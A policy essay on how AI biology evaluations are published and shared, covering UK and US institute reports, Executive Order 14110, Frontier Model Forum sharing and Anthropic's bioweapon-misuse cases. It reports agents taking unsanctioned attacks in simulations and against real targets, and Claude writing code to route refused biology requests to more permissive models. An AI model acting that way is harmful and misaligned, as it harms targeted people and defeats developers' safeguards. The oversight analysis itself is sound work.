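In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others followed, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator sees the work as it happens, rather than only what the company chose to include in a finished report.

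An evaluator embedded at Anthropic might have caught the missing filters by asking for a list of every route to an unprotected model and checking whether the filters were running on each one. Anthropic's own safety staff did not think of the contractors' platforms, and the evaluator might not have either. But the staff also had a report to finish and products to release, so an outsider whose only task was to look for gaps would have had better odds of finding them.

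Embedded evaluators are easier to influence than distant ones because they work alongside the people they are assessing and need their cooperation every day. The company can also end the arrangement, unless a contract or law prevents it. The public will benefit only if the evaluators can publish a disagreement and say when the company has refused a request. For biological risks, at least one evaluator should be a biologist with the clearance to read the threat models.

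Later the same month, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord under which each company is to have an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It may still make auditors more common, since a company will find it awkward to break a promise to the president. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Financial auditing has the same problem, and regulators and professional rules exist partly to limit it.

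### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab raises a similar question about independence. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed in-kind support worth up to £200 million. According to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and hopes to offer access to its models.

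The Lab will be an independent non-profit. It will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Testing its supporters' models before release is not part of its announced role. But its research will also cover biological risks "enabled by advances in AI", and Hindustan Times describes its second aim as ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Staff who use Claude or ChatGPT for this work will almost inevitably learn how dangerous those models are.

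They would then hold findings about the companies that supply two-thirds of the Lab's headline budget. The credits are worth less to the Lab than cash, because it can spend them only on the donors' own products, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value. The credits could still make the Lab dependent on the donors, because a laboratory that has built its research around one company's model can't easily switch if the company withdraws access after an unwelcome publication.

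There are also personal connections between the government and the companies. Matt Clifford, who praised the Lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). That doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, and few people have the relevant experience. But it makes written rules more important, especially on who can publish what the Lab learns about a donor's model and whether the donor can object.

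Britain has kept its main testing body, AISI, separate. AISI is to receive an additional £120 million, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The government could protect the Lab's independence by having it pass any worrying finding about a donor's model to AISI, which could repeat the test and decide how much to publish.

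## What the UK and US institutes publish from their biology tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) often publishes how well a named AI model carries out simulated cyber attacks. Its biology results are much harder to use because it has left out either the models' names or their scores. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), now called CAISI, published biology results for two named models in late 2024, using test questions that were already public.

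### Five models known by colours

UK AISI published the first technical results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. According to its *Fourth progress report*, it ran the tests that April on five models that were already publicly available. The institute called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

The models had to write answers to more than 600 private questions, rather than pick them from a list. The questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of laboratory work. Some were worded as a beginner might ask them and contained misconceptions that the model had to notice. The human experts who took the same test could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Only two of them answered the basic biology set.

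Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave more partial or incomplete answers. An AI model marked the answers and hardly ever accepted one that human markers had rejected. But it was least reliable at identifying partly right answers, the grade that set Yellow apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, it scored 0.52 with the human markers, who scored 0.8 with each other.

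Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers did not know the models' names or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. They learned that several public chatbots answered like someone with a PhD, but not which ones, so they couldn't check whether a company's next model was better. Each developer received the detailed findings for its own model.

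UK AISI did not explain why it used pseudonyms. Safety may have been one reason, because Green complied with up to 28% of a set of harmful questions when testers simply asked, and an attacker who knew its name would have known which model to try first. That is a stronger reason to hide names in the safeguard results than in the biology results, and the institute could have used separate pseudonyms for the two.

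### Two joint reports with American biology results

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the company released the model on 22 October 2024. They did not publish their report until 19 November. They published their report on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) on 18 December, 13 days after that model's release.

Each institute ran its own tests, and both assessed biology. But UK AISI said in both reports that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time" and gave no reason. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted the omission on the day the first report appeared.

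US AISI used five of the eight sections of LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark about practical research tasks. The benchmark came with scores from PhD-level experts. Those experts could use software for the questions on DNA sequences and cloning (copying and joining pieces of DNA), so US AISI gave the models programming tools for those two sections.

| LAB-Bench section | Questions | Sonnet compared with experts | o1 compared with experts |
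|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences, with tools | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
| Cloning, with tools | 33 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Scientific figures | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Data tables | 244 | Similar | Similar |

US AISI describes the biology scores in words and shows them in charts, so readers have to estimate the percentages. It compared the upgraded Sonnet with the previous Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the upgraded Sonnet beat all three on the sequence questions. When it tested o1, it added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison.

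o1 looks worse than Sonnet at sequences in the table, although o1 was the newer model, but this is weak evidence that it was worse. The early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, while the testers had tuned their setup for the Sonnet report to Claude models. The cloning result is also imprecise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 33 questions, compared with about 2 points with 600.

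Two further experiments on o1 show how much its results can depend on the test method. When US AISI asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most common answer, its score rose from below the experts' to about the same level. The institute did not try this on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost. It also rewrote 200 sequence questions so that the models had to supply an answer. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had helped the models. But some wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379, so the lower scores may understate the models' ability.

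US AISI acknowledged that it had not tested Sonnet's knowledge of biological weapons and was uncertain how o1's abilities translated into real risk. It recommended laboratory uplift studies for models that match experts on such benchmarks. Both institutes warned readers not to treat either report as a sign that a model was safe to release.

*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes "significant shortcomings" in both the biology and the safeguard results for Sonnet. That may be fair for the safeguards, but a good score on harmless sequence questions is hardly a shortcoming. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which compares the benchmarks that developers use, rates the restricted Virology Capabilities Test as substantially more informative. US AISI could publish its results freely partly because its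 own test revealed little about how dangerous the model was.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. It has much more on biology than the earlier publications but again omits the names of models and companies.

Many of the charts show the best score so far, so the line rises only when a model beats the record. Readers can see how fast the best models are improving, but not how far behind the others are or whether one company holds all the records. The dates are approximate because the institute plots each model at its first release date, even when it tested a later version.

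Most of the biology scores are given relative to experts' scores. On a set of more than 280 biology questions, models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022 and up to 60% above them in 2025. The experts scored 38%, so the best model got about 61%. On troubleshooting, the experts got 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, which is about 83%, or one wrong answer in six.

The other biology findings are also about particular skills:

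- **Writing protocols.** Models first produced feasible laboratory instructions in late 2024. AI graders scored the instructions, and UK AISI checked a selection of them in a real laboratory.
- **Reading photographs.** In mid-2025, models first beat experts at questions with images, such as pictures of a contaminated dish. UK AISI gives the experts' scores on three tasks (42%, 48% and 64%) but not what the tasks were.
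- **Designing DNA.** Models could find the sequences they needed online but struggled to put them together in the right order. Many chatbot users in Active Site's trial failed at a similar puzzle.

UK AISI also compared virus recovery protocols written by non-experts who had a chatbot with those written by non-experts who had only the internet. The chatbot group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), which is the strongest evidence of uplift in the report. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the chatbot group did, or 3.4 times the rate. If 50% had succeeded, it would mean about 82%, or 1.6 times the rate. UK AISI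 doesn't give either group's success rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many times more likely the chatbot group was to succeed.

UK AISI gives much less detail about its laboratory work with novices. It reports that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a chatbot, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't say how many people took part, what they did, how many succeeded or how a group without a chatbot performed. On its own, "can succeed" would be true if one person in 50 managed it. The phrase was also true of Active Site's trial, which found no significant benefit from chatbots.

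The link with heavier use is also hard to interpret, because people who get further with an experiment have more to ask about. The finding conflicts with Active Site's trial, where heavy users did no better than light ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Differences in the tasks or models may explain the conflict, but readers would need UK AISI's methods to find out. The institute said it aimed to release more of this work later.

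### Biology and cyber in 2026

As of 25 November 2026, UK AISI's blog index listed only two posts from that year under chemistry and biology, both dated 26 October. In one, the institute found that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models made them safer, but that further training might undo this. In the other, it tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, which matters to anyone hoping to control access to those tools. Neither post assesses how much a leading chatbot would help someone with a dangerous task. The index had no second edition of the Trends Report, although UK AISI had planned regular editions.

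Developers' system cards have not reliably filled the gap, as the lack of any disclosed outside assessment of biology for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows.

The same index lists cyber evaluations that name Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. A September post reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers have no similar figures to debate for biology.

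| Publication | Models named? | UK biology results | UK cyber results |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 update | No | Scores for each model | Scores for each model |
| Joint report on Sonnet, 2024 | Yes | Withheld | Success rates |
| Joint report on o1, 2024 | Yes | Withheld | Success rates |
| Trends Report, 2025 | No | Mostly relative to experts | Success rates |
| Posts on single models, 2026 | Yes | None listed | Several |

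UK AISI has even been open about its own cyber failures. Its *Incident Report* discloses that agents it was testing in July 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Avoiding embarrassment is therefore a poor explanation for its silence on biology.

### Why the institute treats biology differently

UK AISI says it withholds the details of high-risk tasks from the Trends Report to prevent misuse, and leaves out names because the report is meant to show trends, not to compare models or developers. Preventing misuse is a good reason to keep the questions and methods secret, but it doesn't apply to the number of novices in a study or the share who succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who also worked at a government laboratory, published every participant's result from a trial with harmless bacteria. Even if UK AISI's tasks were more sensitive, it could still publish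 the numbers and describe the tasks vaguely.

The second reason explains the format of one report, but not why the institute has since named models in its cyber posts. An attacker might choose a chatbot based on a named biology score, but might also choose one based on the news that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated cyber attack from start to finish. There are better reasons to be more cautious with biology results. Companies that read a cyber report can fix their software and tighten their networks, while most readers of a biology score can do very little with it. A successful biological attack could also kill far more people. UK AISI doesn't give these reasons in either joint report or in the Trends Report.

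Contracts with developers are a less convincing explanation. In the report on Sonnet, UK AISI published cyber, software and safeguard results for the same model after the same period of access. A general ban on publishing would have ruled those out, although an agreement could have a special rule for biology. At least one developer, OpenAI, has let an outside group publish biology results for a named model, though that group, SecureBio, may have different terms from the institute's. SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the biological content filters switched off, and reported that the model beat all the human expert scores on SecureBio's question-based tests.

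Cost matters for laboratory studies, but it can't explain why UK AISI withheld findings it already had in 2024. Its question sets are largely automated, and it evaluated 16 models in its first year. Writing a few paragraphs about each model would cost little by comparison.

Classified information may be part of the reason. In May 2024 UK AISI wrote that it was working with government experts to test the abilities most relevant to national security, and if secret intelligence shaped a test, officials might not be free to publish even the score. But it was also working with national security experts on cyber. Most likely, UK AISI has a policy of treating biology as more sensitive, perhaps reinforced by the wishes of developers or security agencies. If so, it should publish the policy, so that readers know whether a missing result means that it found something alarming or that it never publishes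 such results.

### Telling a government finding from a company's account of it

When an institute publishes little about its own tests, companies often describe them instead. For example, much of what the public knows about UK AISI's tests of the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent comes from OpenAI.

When a company's system card describes an institute's findings, the description is the company's claim. Suppose a card says, "UK AISI tested the model and found no serious biological concerns." The company chose the word "serious" and decided what to leave out. The institute might have sent a long report with several worries and one reassuring paragraph, tested only the safeguards, or had just three days with an early version. The sentence is evidence that the institute had access, and probably that it did not object strongly to the wording.

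A finding is independent when the institute publishes it in its own document, or when the company prints a statement that the institute wrote, as in a STREAM attestation. If the company instead reports the finding in its own document, quoting the institute is better than paraphrasing it, but the company still chooses which words to quote. It also matters which version of the model the institute tested and whether its safeguards were on. The joint report on o1 is independent in this sense and gives both details. In it, US AISI and UK AISI state that they tested an early version without all the safeguards of the public one, describe its technical problems and decline to make claims about other versions. A company summarising the same tests could have left out all three points without writing anything false.

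## Government reports on AI and biological threats under Executive Order 14110

US AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with the companies' agreement. At the time, Executive Order 14110 also required developers to report the results of their own tests, including those on biology, to the US government. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order commissioned two studies of AI and biological threats. Both eventually became public, but the order did not require anyone to publish the companies' results.

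### What the order required

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to design, make or acquire biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

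The companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests and what they had done to make them safer. NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use. This interim rule did not require companies to run such tests, so a company that had never tested for biology would have had nothing to report.

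The reporting requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the calculations in the general threshold, so the chatbots available in 2023 probably fell below it.

Section 4.4 commissioned the two studies and set up safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

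| Document | Written by | Sent to | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team results (4.2) | AI developers | Federal government, through Commerce | Publication not required |
| Report on AI and weapons of mass destruction (4.4) | Department of Homeland Security | The president | Fact sheet in April 2024, report in June |
| Study of AI and biosecurity (4.4) | National Academies | The defense secretary and four other officials | Yes, in March 2025 |
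| Annual report on tests of DNA screening (4.4) | Department of Homeland Security | Three White House officials | Publication not required |

Elsewhere in the order, Biden told the Treasury to issue a "public report" on AI and cybersecurity for financial institutions, but he did not use that phrase for any of the documents in the table. The order also required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce biological threats, and required agencies to check whether their public data could help someone develop a weapon. In these data reviews, agencies had to consider that a dataset might be harmless alone but risky in combination with others.

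### The Homeland Security report

The DHS Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished its report in late April 2024. A DHS press release on 29 April included a link to read the report, but it led to a fact sheet (DHS, 2024). *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, an ABC News article, described the public material as "selected excerpts" (Barr, 2024).

Mary Ellen Callahan, the head of the office, said in an interview in FedScoop's *DHS official* that the president's advisers recommended releasing the report itself. The trade outlet MeriTalk dates the 24-page document's release to 21 June, while Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) gives 24 June.

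The office warned that wide access to advanced AI might make it easier for malicious people to plan and carry out attacks. It also found that some chemical and biological AI models had high failure rates and produced false information, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024), though it expected them to become more accurate. Getting access to a laboratory was still an obstacle, but Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports a concern that remotely operated laboratories could help someone work unnoticed. The office also thought AI could help detect an attack early and trace it to its source.

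Much of the risk, in the office's view, came from weak oversight. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that developers were testing their models in different ways, with uneven access to weapons experts, and that the country had no overarching legal framework for AI research. The office's recommendations included:

- common rules across federal agencies on which information about AI and these weapons to classify
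- government training on specific threats for evaluators and red teams who pass background checks or hold security clearances
- criteria for keeping sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases
- a standard framework for outside testing before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterwards
- a "safe harbor" from prosecution for people who report a danger.

None of these was binding. The first two would have been especially useful for tiered publication. Common classification rules would make one agency less likely to publish what another keeps secret, and cleared evaluators could design tests around threats they can't discuss in public.

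### What the released report leaves open

Biden had asked which types of model might pose a risk and how to regulate them, including what safety tests to require. The press accounts describe general weaknesses and a long list of proposals but give no test scores for any model. The office proposed setting thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses" from chatbots, though FedScoop wrote that the report did not make clear what this would involve.

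Callahan stated the most important finding on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) soon after the release. She said her office had found that AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat. Her staff had consulted every major developer of large language models, along with allied governments, academics and think tanks. She did not explain whether the finding was based on tests, what the developers had told her staff, or intelligence.

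This matters because the finding supported a policy. Callahan told Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, that the department was not asking for new regulations "in the first instance" and might reconsider if it identified gaps. That position was sensible if AI gave attackers no real help in 2024 but risky if the office had relied too heavily on the companies, and outsiders couldn't tell which was true. RAND had published its scores with a similar conclusion in January, so readers could judge the evidence. Homeland Security could at least have described the kind of evidence it had without helping attackers.

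The office also recommended that the government give developers benchmarks and guidelines for their own tests rather than red-team private models itself. Most of the evidence would then have stayed with the companies. But US AISI was testing unreleased models by the autumn, so the government did not rely on developers' tests alone.

There is no public sign of a fuller version of the report, and Defense One called the June document "the full report". Callahan mentioned a classified document, but it was a separate Energy Department study of nuclear and radiological threats. She also told Nover that she did not want to "give away too many secrets" about where the threats were, so officials probably knew more than they published. That knowledge could have been in briefings or intelligence files, so it isn't evidence of a classified version of the report, though a classified annex can't be ruled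 out.

### The National Academies study

The National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science, were more open with their report. Anyone can download *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) for free. The Defense Department helped pay for it, as the order required, but the front matter includes a disclaimer that the conclusions don't necessarily reflect the sponsors' views.

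*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* is mainly about biological design tools, which are AI models trained on data such as protein structures. It found that the tools of the time could help design simpler things, such as single molecules, but could not design a new virus. According to a summary figure reproduced in a University of Virginia researcher's overview of the same title (2025), the models were also poor at predicting how a pathogen causes disease.

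A shortage of data was a major reason for caution about what the tools could do. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment. But good datasets are scarce outside a few such areas, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), another post about the study. The committee therefore treated new biological data as the leading indicator of new abilities. It favoured an "if-then" approach over blanket restrictions on research. Under this approach, described in *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), the government applies measures suited to a worrying dataset or ability if one appears.

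One committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claimed.

The committee could make this argument in public because it depends on kinds of tools and data, not on a working design for anything dangerous. Readers can also check whether the missing data has since appeared and revise the conclusion if it has. Telling a malicious reader which data would be useful carries some risk, but producing that data would usually take a large research programme. Homeland Security's "not yet" came with no similar indicator, so readers could not tell when it had gone out of date.

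However, the study's openness doesn't make up for the secrecy of the companies' reports. The National Academies said the committee's task concerned design tools, biological datasets and threats that could spread from person to person on the scale of an epidemic. The companies' red-team results were better evidence on a different question, how much a chatbot helps a novice.

### What the revocation ended

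Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, about two months before the National Academies published their study. The revocation ended the duty to report red-team results. Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but had not finalized it. There appears to be no public count of the biology results the department received while the duty was in force, so nobody outside government can say how much information officials lost when it ended. They may have lost very little if few models were above the threshold.

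The revocation also ended the requirement for annual reports on how well DNA screening stood up to testing. The National Academies study continued because the Defense Department had already commissioned it. The voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also remained in place, but they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

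In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration put CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, in charge of evaluating advanced models for national security risks, including biological ones, working with developers and other agencies. The plan also called for federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It did not restore mandatory reporting by AI developers.

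DNA screening has lasted better than the other biosecurity measures in Biden's order. On 5 November 2026 the White House released a national policy requiring everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NIST will write the standards, much as the order had intended. But the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the responsibility falls on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. The policy may make an attack harder, but officials won't learn from it what a new model can do.

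### Who receives biology results in late 2026

At the federal level, developers now share biology results voluntarily. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to give the government 30 days to examine an advanced model before other trusted partners receive it. The order selects models by their cyber abilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify.

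The administration finalised the detailed framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the records and received 132 pages that revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The framework might cover biology, but only companies and officials would know.

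CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is still the most natural recipient for biology results. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The centre has also stopped publishing its research. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed another outlet's report that the administration had ordered the centre to stop issuing public reports on leading models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

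Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Without published results, outsiders can't tell who is right, or whether the White House has ignored an alarming finding. The 2024 reports on Sonnet and o1, though limited, let readers compare the government's evidence with the companies' claims.

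Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which has usually published its work, so this report may become public too. The White House statement quoted by the Associated Press gives no deadline and does not mention biology. If the council covers biology, it should state whether its conclusions rest on the government's own tests or on what the companies reported, which Homeland Security left unclear in 2024. A bill in Congress would have the next national biodefense threat assessment consider the risks of engineering biology, but it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current session ends in January 2027.

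## Sharing biological findings between AI companies

A developer that hears about a rival's worrying biology result can test its own model the same day, while a government usually has to ask the developer to act. On 28 March 2025, ten days after proposing its reporting tiers, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement that lets its member firms warn one another. All of the members signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

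### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement open only to the Forum's members. The agreement covers only information about serious risks to national security and public safety, including biological ones, and divides it into three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak. Threats are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

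The Forum mentions biology only in the third category, which would cover a trial showing that a model helps novices with dangerous work. A trick that gets a chatbot to answer hazardous questions would be a vulnerability. The definition of a threat fits biology less well, because a scientist who pays for an ordinary account and asks for help with a dangerous virus has not obviously broken into anything or manipulated the model. It is therefore unclear whether a company could use the agreement to warn others about that customer.

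Before the agreement, the Forum tried out briefings based on its members' publications. It notified researchers at other firms about jailbreaks published by Anthropic and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Sharing unpublished findings is legally harder, and the Forum worked with the companies' experts and lawyers for about a year to define the scope and set up protections.

Companies involve lawyers partly because of competition law, since a warning about an unreleased model's biological abilities also shows competitors how capable the model is. The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It doesn't describe the protocols publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether a lawyer monitors the exchanges, whether the sender can stay anonymous or how long a recipient may keep a file.

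The rules on using the information are clearer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. They include designing tests, improving safeguards and creating artificial training data to fix a known safety gap. A company that learns how to get hazardous answers out of a rival's chatbot may train its own chatbot to refuse, but may not advertise that the rival's product is less safe. Subtler breaches would be hard to detect, because engineers can't forget what they learned from a warning about a competitor's model and might use it in other work.

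### What the companies have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had "successfully shared" information covered by the agreement. It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but gives no numbers and describes no individual exchange.

The Forum also used the agreement to develop material on "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, these are questions that a vaccine researcher and an attacker might both ask. The material includes documents on emerging practices for how models answer such prompts, and datasets for testing the answers. The Forum hoped to say more about the material later in 2026, and expects some of the tools it shares to be too sensitive for public release.

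This material could matter more in the long run than the warnings. A warning about a jailbreak loses most of its value once everyone has fixed the problem, but a common set of test prompts could influence for years what six companies' chatbots refuse to discuss. Biologists have an interest in what gets refused, but the update mentions no role for them.

The Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers. In May it was still working on this and exploring how to share with governments. It also said that the first year's exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but didn't describe any. As of 10 September 2026, its news list included no announcement of an outside company joining.

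### One finding, four audiences

In its May brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is continuous, usually voluntary and meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the problem and repairing the damage.

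Suppose a company's testers ask its public chatbot 100 hazardous biology questions. The chatbot should refuse them all, but it answers 40 when the testers phrase them in a certain way. The company's incident response is to check whether the answers are correct, turn on a stricter filter and search its records for customers who have found the same trick.

The company can then send the questions and the phrasing to the other five members. Each runs the same test, and perhaps two of them find the flaw in their own chatbots and fix it within a week. A public warning could have led to the same repairs, but attackers would also have learned about the flaw. Because the agreement is voluntary, the first company could also have chosen not to share what it found.

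No government learns about the flaw through the agreement. The company could voluntarily brief a national AI institute, but the law may not require it to report a flaw that its own testers found before anyone misused it. The case for a formal report is much stronger if the records show that someone outside the company got usable answers. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public commitment by OpenAI or Meta to notify a government when a model crosses a danger threshold.

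The public might read a sentence about the flaw in the next system card, or nothing. Under the Forum's reporting tiers, the company could release more after the fix but would not have to.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before.

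Three of the cases involved viruses. In the first, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had set it up to send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse.

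Claude's contribution varied widely in the other cases. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it about bird flu, but filters on the newer models limited the work to weaker models, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved toxins and venoms. The filters allowed most of that work too, because Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

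Anthropic says it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, as well as the specific biological agents and techniques, but it names the virus in the first case and the type of virus in the other two, and it outlines some of the experiments. It is much stricter about identities. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It says that naming them or their laboratories could put them in danger, which is a good reason for secrecy and a different one from preventing misuse or protecting trade secrets.

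Anthropic says it shared its findings on the first case with the affected AI companies and government authorities. It doesn't name them or say whether it used the Forum's agreement. It identifies no recipients for the other four cases, though it says in the report's introduction that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

Telling the other companies did not solve the problem. The platform's operator regained access to Claude within days, and later added a check to confirm that sensitive biology questions were going to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code. It is unclear whether the developers of those models received no warning, ignored one, or had released models that anyone can download and run without the developers' involvement.

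### How outside experts judged the cases

Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many, and perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology, is much more alarmed in his commentary *Anthropic Park 2*. He quotes Marc Eloit, a retired Institut Pasteur virologist, who saw nothing in the cases that scientists couldn't have done without AI, but thought AI would put the methods within reach of more people.

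The report can't settle Eloit's first point, which is about uplift. An application drafted in an hour suggests that Claude saved time, but nobody knows how long the scientist would have taken alone or whether the application would have been worse.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to determine whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their institution's affiliations and their funding. Anthropic withheld most of this information to protect the researchers, so outside experts could debate whether the topics were dangerous but couldn't investigate the researchers themselves. A government with the full file could investigate them, so it matters which governments received it.

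Wain-Hobson complains that none of the experts mentioned that the users in all five cases had tried to hide their identities and get around Anthropic's controls. His point is relevant but weaker than he suggests, because scientists in a country where Claude is unavailable have to disguise their location to use it for anything, including harmless work.

Some coverage made the findings sound worse than they were. Anthropic had searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported that all 35 involved potentially concerning activity. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote that the company had voluntarily blocked "five concerning chats", although the filters had let much of the work through.

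Gounder's larger point was that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails existed. Common Dreams reported a similar objection from US congressman Greg Casar. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. Companies can't give the public that assurance by warning one another in private.

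### Benefits and objections

Anthropic's first case is the best argument for sharing. A refusal by one chatbot achieves little if another will answer the same question, so how well each company's safeguards work depends partly on its competitors' safeguards. Companies can also share the exact questions and answers with each other, which would be reckless to publish.

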